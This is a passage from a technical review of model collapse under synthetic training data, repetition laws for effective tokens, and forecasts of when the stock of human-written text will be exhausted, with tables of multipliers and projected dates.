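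Repeating the original stories lowered the loss more than adding model-written ones. On a fifth of the collection, three passes over the original text lowered the loss from 2.56 to 1.99. One pass over the same text plus three generations of model-written stories lowered it to 2.28, although this used a third more training tokens. By the same curves, that mixture was equivalent to 140 to 170 million fresh tokens, so η was about 0.2.

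The sampling method had a large effect on the loss. At a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours likely tokens, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth generation, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 19,000 tokens. With accumulation, the loss at the same temperature was 1.75 after four generations. The beam search that Shumailov and colleagues used probably exaggerated the damage in their experiment because it also favours likely tokens.

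However, TinyStories is a favourable test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the experiment contained no human text, and simple stories have few rare facts to lose. In an experiment with 200,000 photographs of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that an image model's error rose slowly even with accumulation, and that details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

### A small share that more data cannot dilute

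An error that stays bounded may also stop falling. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed a linear regression in which a fixed share f of the examples comes from a synthetic source. With d unknown coefficients, n examples in all and noise of variance σ², the error for a large corpus is

error ≈ σ²d/n + f²c²

Here c² measures how far the synthetic source's rule is from the true one. The first term shrinks as the corpus grows, but the second does not, so enlarging the corpus in the same proportions eventually stops helping.

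The next table gives the number of real examples that would produce the same error, calculated from Dohmatob and colleagues' full formula with 100 coefficients and c² equal to σ². They class synthetic data with this value of c² as very low in quality.

| Synthetic share | Worth of 2,000 examples | Worth of 100,000 examples | Limit for any corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 90,100 | 1,000,000 |
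| 10% | 1,580 | 9,120 | 10,100 |
| 33% | 670 | 990 | 1,000 |

Dohmatob and colleagues emphasize that a synthetic share as small as 1% can stop larger corpora from helping. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives 0.1% for the same result, but the formula has no threshold, so any fixed share produces a limit. Making the share ten times smaller raises the limit a hundredfold. In the table, a 1% share does almost no harm until the corpus has thousands of examples per coefficient, whereas the Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 tokens per parameter.

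Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the limit only if the weight falls towards zero, and a developer would need labels to know which examples to down-weight. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier experiments track how collapse develops but do not provide a way to judge an unlabelled corpus.

These results and the work on accumulation mostly answer different questions, though they appear to conflict. For estimating an average, the accumulated pool is always worth at least 0.61n real samples and at most n. The lower bound is the reassuring result, and the upper bound is the kind of limit that Dohmatob and colleagues describe.

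An important limitation of the regression as a model of language is that its real and synthetic examples have the same distribution of inputs. The fitted model therefore cannot distinguish the two sources and has to average their conflicting rules. A language model can often identify the kind of text from the first few sentences and predict each kind separately, which would make the harm from mixing them much smaller.

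Experiments with neural networks support the theory only in part. Two-layer networks that classified handwritten digits reached a plateau as the synthetic share grew. For language, Dohmatob and colleagues used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write children's stories, then mixed these with the stories it was trained on. Larger synthetic shares slowed the fall in loss, but the team predicts a plateau for language models and does not demonstrate one. The original stories were again written by a model, Mixtral.

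### Replies and experiments since 2025

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on replacing earlier data, which does not happen on the web because nobody deletes existing pages when a new model appears. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in loss, though they think scaling laws may change. Three of the four also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are partly defending their own results. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is less optimistic. It warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and recommends an adequate share of real data in every generation.

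The amount of real data may matter as much as its share. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B on instructions, using mixtures of real examples and the model's own output. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it. Sometimes a small set of real examples beat a mixture that contained ten times as many real examples. Because this was fine-tuning, the figure of 1,024 has no direct counterpart in training on web text.

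Other work studies which interventions keep a loop stable. *Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) develops a theory of how much curation a developer needs for performance to keep improving. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports stable improvement when each round's new examples target the model's weak skills. Both approaches add information about what is good or missing, which the loops in the original experiments lacked.

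In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) changed individual tokens in human text instead of generating whole documents, and proved that the error then stays bounded. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof requires the number of edits to shrink by a fixed proportion in every generation, but in a test with GPT-2 the share of edited tokens fell only slightly.

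### Rewrites anchored to natural documents

Nearly all the assumptions behind model collapse fail when a developer deliberately rewrites natural text for training. The developer keeps the original text, chooses the synthetic share, and usually trains on rewrites for only one generation. Each rewrite also starts from a particular page, so a rare fact survives if the rewriter copies it accurately, even if the rewriter would never have produced it on its own.

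Whether training on model output leads to collapse seems to depend on how closely the output follows its source. Kang and colleagues interpret their single-generation experiments as mixed evidence on collapse. Rephrased web pages caused no degradation at the scales they studied, while mixtures with textbooks written from outlines showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. Yu and Xiong train their rewriter to stay close to the source. A rephrasing earns no faithfulness reward if it is more than a quarter longer than its source or if an automatic comparison shows that the meaning is too different. They report that the rewritten corpus kept the overall distribution of the original instead of narrowing.

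The rewriter's outside knowledge also changes the effective sample size. Suppose the generator in the averaging problem had learned from a separate set of n real samples. Pooling n of its outputs with the statistician's own n samples would then give an expected squared error of 0.75σ²/n, equivalent to 1.33n real samples instead of 0.8n, because the outputs would carry information from the separate set.

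The protection also depends on the original page having been written by a person. Models now write a substantial share of new web pages, so a developer who rewrites a recent crawl will sometimes be rewriting another model's output, and any errors in that output will pass into the next generation.

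## Effective tokens in forecasts of data supply

How soon developers will have to rely on repeated and rewritten text depends on how much human text exists and how fast training runs are growing. The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (2022) by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them then at the research group Epoch AI. They revised it heavily in 2024. Their estimate of the supply depends on an assumption about repetition, so the newer repetition laws change the forecast.

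### The stock of human text

Villalobos and colleagues put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens on the indexed web. All three figures are uncertain, and a simulation over their ranges gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. A separate calculation, from the number of internet users and the amount they post, gave 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach.

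Most of this text is low quality, and filtering experiments suggest that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. A middle estimate of 20% leaves about 100 trillion usable tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for repetition. They took the 2023 discount law to mean that repeating text can multiply effective data by at most 3 to 15 times. They thought a gain of 15 would take far more epochs than developers normally use, so they lowered the top of the range to 5. The original limits probably come from the two ceilings that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, 2.9 and 15.4. Those ceilings count only the effective data that repetition adds, so the totals would be 3.9 and 16.4 times the fresh text. Reaching five times the fresh text takes about 5.6 epochs with the higher ceiling and is impossible with the lower one.

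Multiplying 100 trillion usable tokens by about 3.9, the geometric midpoint of the range from 3 to 5, gives about 400 trillion effective tokens, the figure in the paper. Epoch AI's summary of the revision, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. On either figure, most of the effective stock comes from repeat passes over the same text.

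### The date

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run would need the whole stock. They put the largest datasets in 2024 at 10 trillion tokens and estimated that datasets were growing 2.4 times a year. They averaged this trend with a second projection based on compute. The number of tokens is √(20 × compute / 6) under the 6ND estimate of compute and the Chinchilla rule.

The median date for exhausting the stock was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The training run that exhausts it would use about 5 × 10^28 operations, which under the Chinchilla rule means a model with about 20 trillion parameters. If developers train on more tokens per parameter to get models that are cheaper to run, the date moves earlier, to 2027 at five times the Chinchilla ratio and 2025 at a hundred times.

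Epoch AI has since restated this forecast but has not replaced it. In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI estimates the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and expects that training runs could use all of it before 2030. The report gives a growth rate for datasets of 2.7 times a year, while an Epoch AI page on dataset sizes gives 3.7.

Recent models are consistent with the original rate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion a year later, 2.4 times as many. The same page lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released on the same day, so the larger number was probably estimated from compute rather than counted.

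Growth in training compute suggests a similar date. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At that rate, compute would reach 100 times Grok 4's level in mid-2028, 2.9 years after the model's release in July 2025. However, demand for human text could grow more slowly than compute. *AI in 2030* forecasts that more compute will go into reasoning training, where a model practises on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 model is thought to have needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written material for this, from which it generated trillions.

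### How much time a multiplier buys

Suppose demand starts at D₀ tokens and grows by a factor g each year. It reaches a stock S after log(S/D₀)/log g years. Multiplying the stock by m therefore adds

delay = log m / log g years

A stock five times as large lasts 2.3 years longer if demand doubles every year, and 1.8 years longer if demand grows by a factor of 2.4 every year, the rate Villalobos and colleagues used.

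| Multiplier on the stock | Demand grows 2× a year | 2.4× | 2.7× | 3.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 years | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The formula assumes a fixed stock of data. If the stock grows by a factor s each year, the denominator becomes log(g/s). Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, put the growth of data on the internet at about 7% a year in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* At that rate, a multiplier of 5 adds 2.0 years instead of 1.8.

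The delay grows with the logarithm of the multiplier, so large errors in the multiplier move the date by only a year or two. Lowering the top of the range from 15 to 5 shortened the longest delay by 1.3 years. The tenfold uncertainty about the effective stock corresponds to a 2.6-year range in the date. If developers had to discard a quarter of the stock because it contained AI text, the date would come only about four months earlier. A quarter is roughly the share of pages containing AI text that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026.

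*AI in 2030* suggests that images, audio and video might increase the public stock of data ten times or more. A tenfold increase would delay exhaustion by 2.3 years if data use grows 2.7 times a year. The earlier paper concluded that the stocks of images and video were too small to prevent a shortage. It estimated that private messages and closed social networks might delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but using them would be a serious breach of privacy, and no one company holds them all.

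### Multipliers from the 2026 laws

The newer repetition laws give a multiplier of about 5 only for small models. The table applies them to a developer who has five fresh tokens per parameter, a quarter of what the Chinchilla rule calls for, and can train for up to six epochs. The run that exhausts the stock is in roughly this situation, with 100 trillion usable tokens and 20 trillion parameters. An asterisk marks a model larger than any used to fit that law.

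| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Muennighoff and colleagues (M = 15.4) | Qin and colleagues | Chai and Xiong | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 500M | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 7B | 35B | 5.3 | 3.2* | 3.5* | 4.1* |
| 70B | 350B | 5.3* | 2.0* | 3.5* | 2.6* |
| 1T | 5T | 5.3* | 1.3* | 3.5* | 1.5* |
| 20T | 100T | 5.3* | 1.1* | 3.5* | 1.0* |

The column for Chai and Xiong uses their half-value formula. At five fresh tokens per parameter, repeats fall to half the value of fresh text after about six epochs, so five extra passes add 2.5 times the corpus in effective tokens. The column for Lovelace and colleagues combines their one-parameter penalty with the data term from the corrected Chinchilla constants, with training stopped early where more epochs would raise the loss.

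In the last row, the multiplier that matters for the forecast ranges from 1.0 to 5.3. If the forecast starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and a stock of 100 trillion usable tokens, the data runs out in the second half of 2026 with a multiplier of 1, in early 2028 with 3.5, and in the middle of 2028 with 5. None of these laws deserves much trust for a model as large as the one in the last row. Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million parameters, about 33,000 times fewer.

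The columns diverge because the value of a repeat depends on a different quantity in each law. Chai and Xiong found that it depends on tokens per parameter, which is the same in every row. In the law of Qin and colleagues, the ceiling depends almost entirely on the total amount of fresh text, so it keeps falling as the corpus grows. Under the overfitting penalty, an extra epoch raises the loss by the same amount in every row, while its benefit shrinks down the column. For the largest model, a second epoch would lower the data term by less than 0.004 nats and add a penalty of nearly 0.005, so it is best to train on everything once. With the coefficient that Lovelace and colleagues fitted at strong weight decay, the best multiplier for that model rises from 1.0 to about 1.6, which adds half a year to the forecast.

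A single multiplier is therefore most misleading for the models the forecast concerns. A model with 7 billion parameters could train on 100 trillion tokens without repeating any, which is about 14,000 tokens per parameter. Only the largest models will run short of text in general, and no one has measured how much they gain from repetition. The multiplier may also fall as models grow, in which case a constant m in the delay formula overstates the time gained.

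### What developers report

Few developers publish enough detail to show how much text they repeat. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their trend because OpenAI and Google had not reported the sizes of their training datasets. *AI in 2030* says only that the newest leading models are widely believed to rely heavily on synthetic data.

Droste and colleagues are an exception. For each of the three training phases of Soofi S, their appendix lists every source with its token count, number of epochs and share of the total, including sources they considered and left out. The counts are approximate because they come from the datasets' own descriptions, which may be based on different tokenizers. In the main phase, the developers trained the model on the text an average of 1.4 times. Even if every repeat were as good as new text, a multiplier of 1.4 would delay exhaustion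 of the stock by only about five months. The average is low because the developers mainly repeated their better text, whereas the forecast multiplies the whole usable stock.

Trinity Large is a similar example for synthetic text. If all 8 trillion of its synthetic tokens were among the 17 trillion it trained on, about 9 trillion were natural. Counting every synthetic token in full multiplies the natural tokens by 1.9 and gives a delay of about nine months. Counting synthetic tokens as zero gives no delay. The true value lies between these limits, but the developers' report does not establish where.

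These reports also show that the forecast counts tokens inconsistently. Its historical trend uses the number of tokens in each dataset, while its compute-based projection uses the number of tokens a model processes, including repeats. Soofi S has 16 trillion training tokens before repetition and 23 trillion after it, and choosing one count over the other shifts a point on the demand curve by about five months.

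### Synthetic text as a multiplier

The range is wider still for synthetic text. With five fresh tokens per parameter and three paraphrases of each document, the paraphrase law of Qin and colleagues gives a multiplier of 3.9 for a model with 100 million parameters, which is within the range of model sizes they studied. Extrapolating the law gives 1.2 at 7 billion parameters, or about three months of delay, and practically 1 at 70 billion.

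The fivefold saving in natural tokens that Roberts and colleagues estimated at 22 billion parameters would delay the exhaustion of natural text by 1.8 years. At a large enough scale, their law makes the multiplier, and so the delay, infinite. But the gain nearly disappeared on a better natural corpus, so five is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

Yu and Xiong present SynPro as a way past the "data wall", the point where progress stalls for lack of human text. Its effective token counts were 3.4 to 8.6 times those from repetition when measured by accuracy, equivalent to 1.4 to 2.5 years of extra supply. They were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as high when measured by held-out loss, equivalent to three to five months. The projected date of the data wall therefore depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of growth rate.

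The quantity of synthetic text is not the obstacle. Villalobos and colleagues cite an early 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, nearly half the usable stock of human text.

The compute needed to produce synthetic text depends on the model that writes it. By the formula that Roberts and colleagues use, rewriting the 100 trillion usable tokens three times with a 1.7-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, a negligible fraction of the 5 × 10^28 in the training run that exhausts the stock. If the rewriter were as large as the model being trained, it would take about 2.4 × 10^28, adding almost half to the compute for the run. Text for reasoning training takes more compute per useful token, because a model may need several attempts at each problem and a second model may have to judge them.

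Paying people to write would be far more expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that employing ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year and produce 70 trillion words, or nearly 90 trillion tokens. That is almost as much text as the whole usable stock, and at current growth rates it would postpone exhaustion by about nine months.
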